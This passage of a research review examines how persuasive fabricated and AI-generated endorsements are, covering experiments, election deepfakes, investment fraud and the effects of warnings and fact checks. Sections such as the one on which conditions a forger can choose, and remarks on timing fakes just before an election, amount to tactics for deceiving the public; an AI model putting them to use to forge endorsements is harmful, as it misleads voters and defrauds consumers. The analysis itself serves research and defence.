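| Followers' social identity | 0.54 (0.46 to 0.62; 38) | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.55; 3) | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22; 1) |
| Fit between influencer and brand | 0.45 (0.31 to 0.57; 18) | 0.40 (0.15 to 0.61; 2) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06; 2) |
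| How much the influencer interacts with followers | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.59; 11) | 0.51 (0.33 to 0.65; 13) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.31; 3) |

Fit correlates with purchases nearly as strongly as with intentions, but many of those purchases were probably self-reported in surveys. Its correlations with sales are close to zero, but two samples are too few to show that fit changes what people say and not what they buy. Brands mostly hire influencers who suit them, so sales data may include too few bad matches to measure the effect of fit. Winfrey's book club also shows that a trusted person's recommendation can affect real sales.

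The participants are another reason not to apply these results directly to the public. Brockington (2015), in *Towards an international understanding of the power of celebrity persuasions*, notes that an earlier review of 32 papers found stronger responses among Americans and college students than among others. Experiments on American students may therefore overstate how much celebrity endorsements influence other people.

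### Which conditions a forger can choose

An advertiser has to pay for the conditions that seem to make an endorsement more effective. The celebrity who best fits a product may be too expensive, unwilling to promote it or under contract to a competitor. But a forger can match any celebrity to any product and try several versions. The forger can also fake implicit support at no extra cost, such as a picture of a singer drinking a particular coffee.

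An endorser who fits the product well may be less surprising, and surprise made newspaper endorsements more informative. People expect a runner to wear running shoes, for example. A forger could get both fit and surprise by choosing an expert whom people would expect to prefer something else, such as a champion runner wearing shoes made by her sponsor's rival. However, the fans who understood why this was surprising would also know about the sponsorship, and might suspect a fake.

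A forger only partly controls how familiar people are with what is being endorsed. A newly invented investment scheme is unfamiliar, but a famous candidate or an established brand is already familiar. The forger can exploit an existing bond between an influencer and their followers but can't create one. The forger also can't remove the seals, reviews and expert advice that compete with the fake, or make people believe it is real.

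The best choice of endorser may also depend on when the audience will act. Nearly all the experiments measured attitudes immediately after the advertisement. Knoll and Matthes cite an exception, Eisend and Langner (2010), which found that a celebrity's attractiveness had most of its effect straight away, while expertise mattered more after a delay. A fraudster who wants payment within minutes might therefore do best to fake an attractive celebrity, while someone trying to influence a vote weeks later would have more reason to fake an expert.

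## Experiments with fabricated endorsements and other deepfakes

Researchers invented celebrity endorsements for their experiments long before AI could produce convincing ones, but very few have tested an endorsement that AI made in a real person's voice or likeness. Most deepfake experiments use fake scandals. Their results show how often people mistake a fake for something real, but reveal much less about whether a fake endorsement would persuade anyone.

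### Fabricated endorsements of candidates and causes

*Measuring the Effects of Deepfakes on Voting*, by Peloquin-Skulski, Feizi and colleagues, describes a direct test of how the format of a fake endorsement affects the way people say they would vote. The experiment compares a control group with groups that receive the same presidential endorsement of a candidate as text, an AI-generated image or an AI-generated video. The researchers predict that images will work better than text and video best of all, and that an endorsement from the participant's own party will help the candidate. They have presented the design and these predictions, but no results.

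Participants also rate whether the image or video is authentic and whether the event really happened. These ratings could help researchers tell whether an endorsement failed because people didn't believe it or because they didn't care about it. But a simple comparison of believers with doubters would be misleading, since people who already like the candidate may be more likely to believe the endorsement. Comparing the formats would also require a very large sample if their effects differ by only a point or two.

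In an undergraduate thesis at the University of Arkansas, *The Impact of AI-Generated Celebrity Endorsements in Political Advertising*, Richards (2026) showed participants an advertisement for a fictional candidate who wanted a maximum age for elected officials. One version used an AI-generated copy of the country singer Dolly Parton's voice, and the other used an AI-generated endorser who was not famous. People in the Parton group liked the candidate more, trusted the advertisement more and were less likely to recognise that AI had made it. Their support for age limits was no higher, so the endorsement seems to have helped the candidate but not the policy.

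The unknown endorser plays the same role as the unknown resident in the bridge-bond example, so the comparison should isolate the effect of fame. However, the two voices may have differed in other ways. If the copy of Parton's voice sounded more natural, listeners would have trusted it more and suspected AI less, whoever it belonged to. Using several celebrities and several unknown voices would reduce this problem. The study also had no group without an endorser, so it can't show whether Parton raised opinions of the candidate or the unknown voice lowered them. Parton's keenest fans did not like the candidate significantly more than other participants did, contrary to what balance theory predicts, but Parton is so widely popular that there may have been few sceptics to compare them with.

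Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, tested invented supporters instead of a stolen identity. They studied the campaign for South Africa's Western Cape province to become independent, which draws most of its support from White residents. Groups in the campaign had used AI to create non-White supporters for their advertisements. Wack and Parry recreated one of these advertisements with three male avatars, one Black, one White and one a person of colour (a separate official category in South Africa). All three read the same script. After exclusions, the sample included 745 participants who watched an avatar and 130 who saw no video.

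Black participants who saw the Black avatar guessed that about 7 more residents in every 100 would vote for independence than Black participants who saw another avatar did (95% interval about 1 to 14). They also felt about 7 points warmer towards the movement on a 0–100 scale, but this interval runs from just below zero to 15. These figures are approximate conversions of the published coefficients. Across all ethnic groups, sharing the avatar's ethnicity made no detectable difference. The evidence is fragile because it comes from one subgroup, in which only one of two results was significant. A clearer effect on perceived support does make sense, because a Black man praising the movement is direct evidence that at least one Black resident supports it, if viewers think he exists.

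Many viewers probably suspected that AI had made the video. When asked how likely this was, participants gave an average answer of 2.84 out of 4. Half had seen an on-screen note disclosing the use of AI. The note had no detectable effect on support, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

*Examining consumer appraisals of deepfake advertising* (2025) reports three experiments in which people judged high-quality deepfake product advertisements much as they judged the originals. A good fake may therefore work about as well as a genuine advertisement, but the experiments do not show how much of the genuine advertisement's effect came from the person in it.

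AI can also fabricate an endorsement from a dead leader, who can't deny it. Before Indonesia's 2024 elections, a Golkar Party politician posted an AI-generated video of the former dictator Suharto urging people to vote for the party's candidates, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Suharto died in 2008, so viewers who knew this could not have thought the recording was real. If it persuaded them, it must have been because they were fond of Suharto or believed he would have approved of the candidates.

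No experiment seems to have measured how a deepfake of a dead leader affects votes. The closest is a 2023 study by Lu and Chu, included in the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched deepfakes of people the researchers had described as dead, then answered questions about their support for a policy and their willingness to campaign. No participants received the same message in another medium, so the study cannot show how much difference the deepfakes made.

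There is therefore very little direct evidence. Richards's thesis appears to report the only completed experiment with a false political endorsement in a real celebrity's voice, and we cannot estimate from it how many votes such an endorsement would change.

### AI text written as public figures

A forged quotation needs no voice or picture, so it only has to sound like something the person would say. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can write such text. They took 520 answers that 112 public figures had given on *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer the same questions while impersonating those people, and gave it only the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article.

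In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 Britons rated the answers without knowing that AI had written some of them. They rated the AI's answers as more authentic, more coherent and more relevant to the question. The table shows the advantage in authenticity, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that every difference favoured the AI.

| What participants saw | AI's advantage in authenticity |
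| --- | --- |
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.55 |
| One answer, the speaker's name and a short biography | 0.25 |
| The real and AI answers side by side | 0.28 |

Participants rated real answers as clearly less authentic when the researchers attributed them to the wrong public figure.

The imitations may have been more convincing than the real answers partly because those were transcripts of live speech, and some of the speakers dodged the question. The AI also started from a summary of what each person was known for, so it could write what a reader would expect from, say, a Conservative former minister. Real politicians match such expectations less closely. The AI had noticeable habits, such as repeating words from the question and hardly ever writing "I think", but these don't seem to have made readers suspicious.

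For a forger, it matters more whether the text stays convincing when it attributes a false position to someone. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers whose content participants had judged to be different. In 13 pairs, the AI took a different stance from the real speaker. They estimate from this that about 13% of all the AI answers expressed a different stance. However, they never told the AI which side to take, and a stance it based on a biography is likely to be plausible. A left-wing politician's sudden endorsement of a right-wing candidate would be much harder to make convincing.

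Herbold and colleagues also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. Their results are good evidence that AI can write a believable quotation from little information. The endorsement experiments with invented quotations, such as the one that attributed a library policy to Taylor Swift, are better evidence of what happens once people believe such a quotation.

### Video compared with text

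Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies from before May 2024 and found inconclusive evidence on whether deepfakes are more persuasive than fake text. Many people expect fake video to be more dangerous because people tend to believe what they see, but many of the experiments had no comparison with text, so they could not have shown that deepfakes were more persuasive.

In autumn 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger made this comparison with 5,724 Americans. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how participants scrolled through a news feed. Some saw an invented scandal about the Democratic politician Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, text or a comedy-style impersonation. Others saw a real attack advertisement or no fake news.

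In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Gillian Murphy and colleagues report a smaller comparison from Ireland. They asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with easily available tools. They then showed 443 people false, damaging stories about Irish politicians, mixed with true ones, and asked whether they remembered the events. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, gives the rates of false memory. The table compares the two studies.

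| Format | Believed the Warren scandal | Remembered the invented Irish event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 42% | 6% |
| Audio | 44% | 14% |
| Video | 42% | 14% |
| Video made with a paid service | not tested | 25% |

If the six groups in the Warren experiment were about equal in size, the difference between video and text has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 4 points. That rules out a large advantage over text for 2020-quality videos, but not for today's much better ones. The deepfake did not damage opinions of Warren more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

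In the Irish study, the paid service produced more false memories than the free tools, so better technology may make deepfakes more effective. But the groups were small. If each version had about 110 viewers, the 8-point gap between text and the student's own deepfakes has a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 16 points. False memory is also a different outcome from belief. Some participants may have said they remembered an event because it resembled something they had seen in the news.

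The effects on voting intentions were inconsistent. Murphy and colleagues say the deepfakes reduced voting intention by up to 20% in some cases, while Hedrih gives figures of 23% for the paid version and 31% for audio alone. Hedrih's figures are for deepfakes of Simon Harris; those of the other politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect. A larger effect from audio than from video would be hard to explain if people were persuaded by seeing the politician's face.

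Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found stronger evidence for video. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos about sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced intentions to vote for the politician, while text-only fakes did not. Using several scandals makes the result less dependent on any single video. But the damage was the same whether the videos were made with AI or simple editing. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, found that people did not consider audiovisual fakes more credible than the same disinformation in other forms.

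In Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues' *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), participants watched an educational video about viruses with either the real presenter or an AI-generated face, voice or both. Participants found the fakes, which the researchers made in 2023, less credible but learned about as much from them. If the same is true of endorsements, viewers may remember that a singer supported a candidate even if the video looked a little strange. However, the presenter was unknown, and people have little reason to resist facts about viruses.

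The most recent comparison, an experiment at Utah Valley University with 632 Americans, used current tools (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, June 2026). Participants said how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about housing assistance, watched a real or AI-made video for or against it, and answered again. They then learned that the video might be fake. Among those who had watched an AI-made video, 58.7% thought it was real and 16.4% identified it as a deepfake. Participants who knew a lot about deepfakes did no better than those who knew nothing.

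Participants apparently could not tell the fake videos from the real ones. They guessed "real" for 58.7% of the fakes and 56.5% of all the videos, which implies about 54% for the real ones if half the participants saw each kind. The speakers were unknown, however, so viewers could not compare them with a familiar face or voice.

Amacher and colleagues also conclude that the AI-made videos influenced opinions as effectively as the real ones, but their method cannot support this. They recorded the size of each person's change in opinion and ignored its direction. Someone who turned against the measure after watching a video in favour of it therefore counted as influenced, and so did someone who answered carelessly the second time. The study also had no comparison group that watched no video, so it could not show how much answers change anyway. The results could have looked much the same if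 neither kind of video had persuaded anybody.

These experiments suggest that fake text is almost as persuasive as fake video, though video may sometimes have an advantage. AI probably matters more because it makes fakes cheap to produce and hard to recognise than because video is especially persuasive.

### From fake scandals to fake endorsements

Apart from the Utah videos and the virus lesson, the fakes in these comparisons discredit the person they show. But Wack and colleagues point out that many of the political deepfakes in circulation are meant to boost a candidate. Evidence about scandals can help with only some parts of estimating an endorsement's effect.

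The average effect of a fake depends on how many people believe it and on what happens to everyone else:

average effect = (share who believe it × effect on believers) + (share who do not × effect on non-believers)

In the governor example, the endorsement added 3 points when readers believed it. Suppose 58.7% of people believe a fake version is real, as in the Utah experiment. If the others ignore it, the average effect is about 1.8 points. If they resent the deception and move 1 point away from the bond, the average falls to 1.3 points. If they still move 1 point towards the bond because they like the governor, it rises to 2.2. We know a fair amount from deepfake experiments about the share who believe, less about how non-believers react, and almost nothing about how a believed endorsement affects opinions of the thing endorsed.

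Endorsements may well be easier to believe than scandals. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out the deepfakes from a feed of eight videos. Washington University in St. Louis reports that 89% recognised a fake in which Trump announced his resignation before the election, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made a mild point about an opponent's tax plan. Most endorsements are more like the Clinton clip. The comparison rests on only two videos, which differ in more than how surprising they are, but the gap supports the earlier conclusion that an endorsement can be too surprising for a forger to use.

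Prior opinions also affect whether people believe a clip is real. Only 58% of Democrats believed a genuine clip of Trump urging people to take care during the pandemic, compared with 81% of Republicans. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people found a deepfake more credible if they agreed with its message. A fake endorsement would therefore be most believable to people who already like the candidate, whose opinions have the least room to improve. It might still get them to vote or donate.

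The hardest part of a fake endorsement is transferring approval from the endorser to the thing endorsed, whereas a fake scandal only has to change what people think of the person shown. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports an experiment that tests this transfer, although they designed it to study reputational damage. They surveyed over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). Americans saw either a genuine political address or a deepfake in which the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch deepfake showed the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an extreme speech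 against immigration.

Both fakes in effect show a politician endorsing a cause that the politician's supporters dislike. American participants did not become more favourable to the Capitol riot after watching the Pelosi fake. Opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell, most among people who had supported them. This fits balance theory and resembles how Trump supporters turned against *Nature* after it endorsed Biden.

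This was a harder test than most forgers would choose. Viewers had strong opinions about the riot, and the speech was so out of character that they rated the video as much less believable than the genuine one. A fake in which Pelosi backed an obscure candidate for a local office would avoid both problems. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a trusted face is enough to make people accept any claim, but it didn't test how persuasive one would be on a subject the audience has no opinion about.

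A fake can also affect people who don't believe it. Viewers of the Pelosi and Buma videos thought less of both politicians even though they mostly saw through the deception. In Austria, Weikmann and colleagues showed 802 people a real video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, or one of three misleading versions: the real video with a false caption, a crudely edited video, or a deepfake. Viewers found the deepfake and the edited video not very credible, yet both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also made them think less of von der Leyen.

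Exposed fakes may keep some of their effect only when they are negative, which would exclude endorsements. *Deepfake smiles matter less* reports an experiment that measured people's emotional reactions to faces they thought were real or AI-generated. Angry faces had much the same effect either way, but smiles lost much of their immediate effect when people thought they were fake. The researchers conclude that labels may be especially likely to weaken the effect of positive content. This is possibly because an angry face signals a threat that could be dangerous to ignore, while a smile matters only if the person means it. The same seems true of an endorsement, whose value depends on the endorser really approving.

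The faces in that experiment were not trying to persuade anyone, so this is suggestive at best. Researchers could settle the matter with a simple experiment. They would show one group a fake endorsement and another a fake scandal about the same politician, tell half of each group that the clip is fake, and measure how much of each effect remains. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Fact checks, warnings and disclosures

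Dan's results on correction are the most encouraging. Reading a journalist's fact check after a fake scandal video substantially reduced or eliminated the damage to the politician. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, fact checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

The two results may be compatible. A fact check works by removing a false belief. If Dan's viewers thought less of the politician because they believed the scandal, learning the truth should have restored their opinion. Viewers of the Pelosi video mostly hadn't believed it, so the fact check had little belief to remove, and the damage must have come from something else, such as the unpleasantness of watching Pelosi say it. If this explanation is right, fact checks should work well against a plausible endorsement, since most of its effect would depend on people believing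 that the endorser approved.

The damage to Pelosi and Buma had also largely faded by the end of the week, with or without a fact check. American participants who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, so the damage might last longer when a fake keeps reappearing in people's feeds. If the effects of fake endorsements fade at a similar rate, a fake that appears the day before an election is more dangerous than one that appears two weeks earlier, and it leaves less time for a correction.

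Warnings before a video seem to have a limited effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. People watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and some were warned beforehand that this particular video was fake. The confession still influenced people who had been warned. But confessions are negative and hard to disregard, so this result might not apply to praise for a candidate.

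*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* is more relevant to endorsements because the researchers varied the speaker's credibility. In one experiment, about 1,000 people watched a deepfake of a supposed witness, whom the researchers described as highly credible or not. A deepfake warning had a large effect on whether people thought the video was fake and a smaller effect on whether they considered its information reliable. People relied more on the witness when described as credible, but they were no less likely to think the video was a deepfake.

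The warning reduced perceived reliability more when the witness was credible, as the source credibility account predicts. This is encouraging for the case of trusted endorsers, because the warning removes part of the benefit of using a trusted name.

Powers, Johnson and Killian tested disclosure in advertising where nobody's identity had been stolen. They showed 318 people in the United States and India a marketing video with a synthetic presenter, and told some of them that the presenter was synthetic. Disclosure reduced intentions to buy, apparently because people trusted the presenter less. The effect was stronger among women and people with higher incomes. The researchers expected cynicism about other people's motives, which is more common in India, to change how disclosure worked, but found no significant evidence that it did.

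The experiment was small for so many comparisons. With two equal groups, it could reliably detect only an overall difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and differences between men and women or between countries would have to be about twice as large to be detected. The role of trust is less certain than the effect of disclosure, because the researchers randomly assigned disclosure but only measured trust. People who disliked the product for some other reason may have rated the presenter as less trustworthy.

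The content of a disclosure may matter as much as its presence. Karpinska-Krakowiak and Eisend (2024), in *Realistic Portrayals of Untrue Information*, ran three studies with deepfaked advertisements, which show people saying or doing things they never did. Consumers recognised the advertisements as synthetic only if something clearly indicated it. A simple notice that the original message had been altered did not make the portrayal seem less realistic. An extended notice, which explained what the alteration meant for the advertisement and the consumer, made people less inclined to treat the content as factual, although the portrayal still looked just as real.

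This distinction matters for endorsements because "Made with AI" describes how a video was produced, but not whether the person in it approves of the product. A singer might have licensed a digital double, so the approval may be genuine, and viewers who see only the short label can reasonably assume that it is. Wack and Parry's experiment used this kind of label. A notice saying "this singer has not endorsed this candidate" would address the false belief directly and would probably work better, but a platform would have to check with the singer first.

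*Examining consumer appraisals of deepfake advertising* adds that disclosure can help or harm an advertisement, depending partly on when it appears. An honest advertiser might therefore disclose when it does the advertisement the least damage. A forger would not disclose anything, so the useful labels are those a platform or journalist can add without the forger's cooperation.

General warnings about fakes can also make people distrust genuine content. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after learning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the one fake and no other video, and nearly half picked more than one. In the Irish study, a third of participants thought a true story was false. People who are suspicious of everything would be harder to fool with a fake endorsement, but they would also ignore more real ones, including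 a doctor's advice to get vaccinated.

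## Fake endorsements observed in elections and fraud

The best-known synthetic endorsement spread because the candidate it favoured reposted it. In August 2024 Donald Trump shared AI-made images of Taylor Swift on his platform Truth Social, including one of her dressed as Uncle Sam, and accepted the supposed endorsement. He later said he knew nothing about the images. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris on 10 September. According to Michigan Public's *Taylor Swift has endorsed Kamala Harris for president*, Swift wrote that the episode had stirred fears about AI and had given her a reason to share her "actual plans for this election as a voter".

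The fake may therefore have helped Trump's opponent, although Swift had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020 and might have backed Harris anyway. Few people could correct a fake as effectively as Swift, who has an enormous audience and had eight weeks left before the election. A forger can avoid such a correction by impersonating someone less famous or by waiting until the evening before the election.

### Fakes in other elections

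On 17 May 2025, the night before Buenos Aires voted for its city legislature, an AI-made video spread on X in which former president Mauricio Macri appeared to withdraw his party's lead candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and ask supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri's party complained, and the city's electoral tribunal ordered X to remove the video. Macri's voters trusted him, and the switch was surprising but believable because the two parties had often voted together in Congress. Adorni came first with about 30% of the vote and Lospennato third with about 16%, but he had already been ahead of her in the polls, so the result doesn't show how many people the video misled.

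Before the Bihar state election in India in autumn 2025, a video circulated in which the actor Manoj Bajpayee appeared to support an opposition party. Bajpayee said that it was a doctored version of an advertisement he had made for a streaming service, and that he supported no party. Simple editing may be enough to turn genuine footage of a celebrity's endorsement into a fake endorsement of something else.

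A fake endorsement can also promote a behaviour. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which an AI-generated voice resembling Joe Biden's urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned it. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, banned AI-generated voices in such calls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). The call became famous, but it may have kept few people from voting. In Texas, the genuine recorded calls from Governor Rick Perry had no detectable effect on turnout.

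### How common AI images were in Canada's election

Famous cases don't show how common such fakes are. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic count in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts made on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the six days around the April 2025 vote, and it flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. They call all of these deepfakes, but many were jokes, artwork or edited logos.

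In a test on images from the same platforms, the detector flagged 77.9% of the AI-generated images and 0.8% of the real ones. If its error rates were the same in the full sample, about 6.6% of the images in that sample were AI-generated, and roughly one in eight flagged images was real.

Most of these images reached few people. On X, the detector flagged 7.9% of image posts, but those posts received 0.5% of the views, so the average flagged post had about a seventeenth as many views as the average unflagged one. Politically harmful fakes received 0.1% of all views. The accounts that posted the most fakes generally had modest followings, and accounts with many followers posted few.

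Images that imitated realistic scenes or news photographs were less common but drew more views than most other kinds of political fake. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the main danger comes from a few believable fabrications rather than many obvious ones. That is plausible, though the realistic images may also have come from accounts with larger audiences.

The study has no category for endorsements. A language model sorted the fakes into seven groups, and a fake endorsement could fall under "fabricated" or under "propaganda", which covers anything that promotes a leader, party or ideology. The low average reach is also a poor guide to what happens when a prominent person shares a fake, as Trump did with the Swift images.

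### Advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Campaigns can pay for the reach that most Canadian fakes lacked. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has counted AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms. The table combines figures from its report *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) and Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026).

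| Count in 2026 | Advertisements | Estimated spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | 33 | $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | $80 million |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million |

After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put spending on promoting these ads at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections. The ratio is so large mainly because the implied 2024 spending was only about $60,000. The 2026 total is still small compared with all political advertising. Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an October estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertisements, so the $137 million was less than 1.4% of it.

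The Wesleyan researchers found the advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring. They included any advertisement that used AI visuals, whether or not it impersonated anyone. One in the New York governor's race showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children. The researchers consider their count an underestimate, since 69% of the advertisements they had identified by September carried no AI disclaimer.

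These totals don't separate endorsements from attacks, so the number of fake endorsements is unknown, but it was probably small. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. Solender was writing about attack advertisements, so the examples from six races, all of them attacks, don't show what share of the total were attacks. Caldwell (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*, reports that campaigns also used AI videos to "amplify endorsements from allies". Those videos were not synthetic endorsements if the allies really supported the candidate.

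Campaigns may prefer attacks to fake endorsements because the endorsements are easier to discredit. If a popular singer denies supporting a candidate, the singer's fans will probably believe it, as with Swift. But when a politician calls an attack a lie, many voters see the denial as self-defense. Campaigns also have less need to fake endorsements than to fake embarrassing statements by an opponent, because they can ask their allies for real endorsements.

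Some of the attacks come close to inventing an unpopular supporter for an opponent. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. In Michigan, an outside group put the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed into an invented family photograph with Hasan Piker, a podcaster. The experiments on backlash suggest that this tactic could work better than inventing a popular supporter for one's own side.

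Other campaigns invented a candidate's support for an unpopular policy. *The AI deepfake election is starting to get litigious* (Walker, 2026) reports that the Wisconsin congressman Derrick Van Orden posted a video in which an AI copy of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, promised free healthcare to "every illegal alien". Cooke had never said this. The video has the form of a synthetic policy endorsement, but Van Orden wanted to turn viewers against Cooke, not win support for the policy.

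Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the advertisements failed. The Texas Senate race is weak evidence for this. The Democrat James Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, but Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the advertisements, and Republicans did badly in the midterms generally. Without the fakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the fakes annoyed voters. Comparing candidates who faced many fakes with those who faced few would not settle the question either, because campaigns spend most on close races.

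### Fake endorsements in fraud

Fraudsters often need to persuade only a tiny share of the people who see a fake endorsement. During the 2025 Canadian election, Facebook advertisements laid out like news reports showed a fake version of Prime Minister Mark Carney recommending an investment platform. In Britain, fraudsters have made the television doctor Hilary Jones appear to recommend a blood pressure remedy that he had never endorsed.

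In a typical investment fraud, a person clicks on an advertisement with a fake endorsement, leaves a phone number and pays a small deposit. A supposed adviser then calls, shows the person invented profits and asks for larger sums over weeks or months. In March 2025 an international group of journalists published leaked files from a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, that worked this way. About 6,000 people had lost some $35 million, an average of nearly $6,000 each. The call centre attracted them partly through fake endorsements by celebrities such as Martin Lewis, who gives financial advice on British television, but the callers did much of the persuading.

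Official figures are far larger but less specific. Americans reported losing $5.7 billion to investment scams in 2024, according to the FTC, which does not publish a separate figure for fake endorsements. The total includes schemes that involved no celebrity and no AI. Many victims never report their losses, so the true total is higher, but nobody knows how much of it depended on a fake endorsement.

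*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture of what people do with cloned voices. It identifies 82 distinct risks, using 569 incidents from an AI incident database, the FTC and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, along with reports from 1,067 Americans and 2,221 Reddit discussions. These sources are good for discovering kinds of harm, but they can't show how common each kind is, because people chose what to report.

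Sharma and colleagues also mention criminals who used synthetic voices of executives to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. This is impersonation but not an endorsement. An employee can obey a fake instruction from the boss without believing that the payment is a good idea, so the size of such losses is weak evidence of how persuasive a fake celebrity would be.

An experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, comes closer to measuring investors' responses. In 2025 the commission reported that participants put 22% more hypothetical money into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. A simulated browser tool that flagged suspicious offers reduced investment in the scams by 31%. The 22% difference reflects the effect of improving the whole scam with AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a trusted endorser. People also risk hypothetical money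 more readily than their savings. A better test would offer all participants the same investment with a fake celebrity, an unknown presenter or no presenter, and tell them afterwards that the offer was not real.

### Why these figures cannot show how many beliefs changed

The number of fakes does not show how many people saw them, and view counts do not show how many viewers believed a fake or changed their minds because of it. For example, two fake endorsements that each reached a million people would look the same in these counts, even if one circulated among the candidate's supporters and changed no votes while the other reached undecided voters and persuaded 1 in 200, or 5,000 people.

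Total financial losses don't show how many people believed a fake endorsement, though they seem closer to a measure of belief because the victims acted. One person who loses $500,000 adds as much to the total as 1,000 people who lose $500 each, and someone who believes the endorsement but has no savings adds nothing. Some victims had probably decided to invest before they saw the advertisement, and the fake endorsement only determined which fraudster got their money.

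The missing cases could also change the conclusions. Researchers mostly count fakes that a detector, a journalist or a disclaimer has revealed, so the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missed. The Canadian study covered only images on three platforms, so it missed the fake Carney advertisements on Facebook, as well as videos, cloned voices and anything sent in private messages. It also couldn't count forged written quotations, which are the easiest synthetic endorsements to make.

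Evidence from local elections is also limited. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics collected 71 examples of AI use in elections, many of which the national press had already covered. *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* explains that they could not filter for AI-generated content because the metadata was missing. They did find some little-known examples in county and state races, where endorsements tend to have more influence and few journalists are there to expose a fake.

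Some high figures make fakes seem more common than they are. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of recordings of celebrities and politicians in which 17.2 of 37.9 hours were fake. Researchers assembled it to test detectors and deliberately included plenty of both real and fake audio, so the proportion of fakes in it doesn't show how common they are among the recordings people hear.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

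Convincing fakes also let people deny things they really said. Researchers call the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, considers this a bigger worry than people being fooled by AI, according to *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026).

In 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording in which he and others discussed the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Investigators found that the recording was genuine. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and compared them with 106 comments on a March 2024 post that shared a fake recording, in which the head of the army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians.

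| Post | Comments that trusted it | Comments that distrusted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ardol's false claim that AI had made a genuine recording | 1.9% | 91.4% |
| The fake al-Burhan recording, presented as genuine | 9.4% | 82.1% |

Ardol's denial therefore convinced almost none of these commenters. Many said that AI could not have imitated the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now, so a similar denial might work better today.

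Commenters mostly judged the post by its source and by their own politics, so the 82% in the second row is not the share who recognised the fake. Only about 10% of the reasons Mohamed identified for distrusting the post concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who had posted it. Another 16% came from people who seemed to accept the recording but disputed the accompanying text. The most-liked comments are also not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, and Ardol already had a poor reputation among the people who replied.

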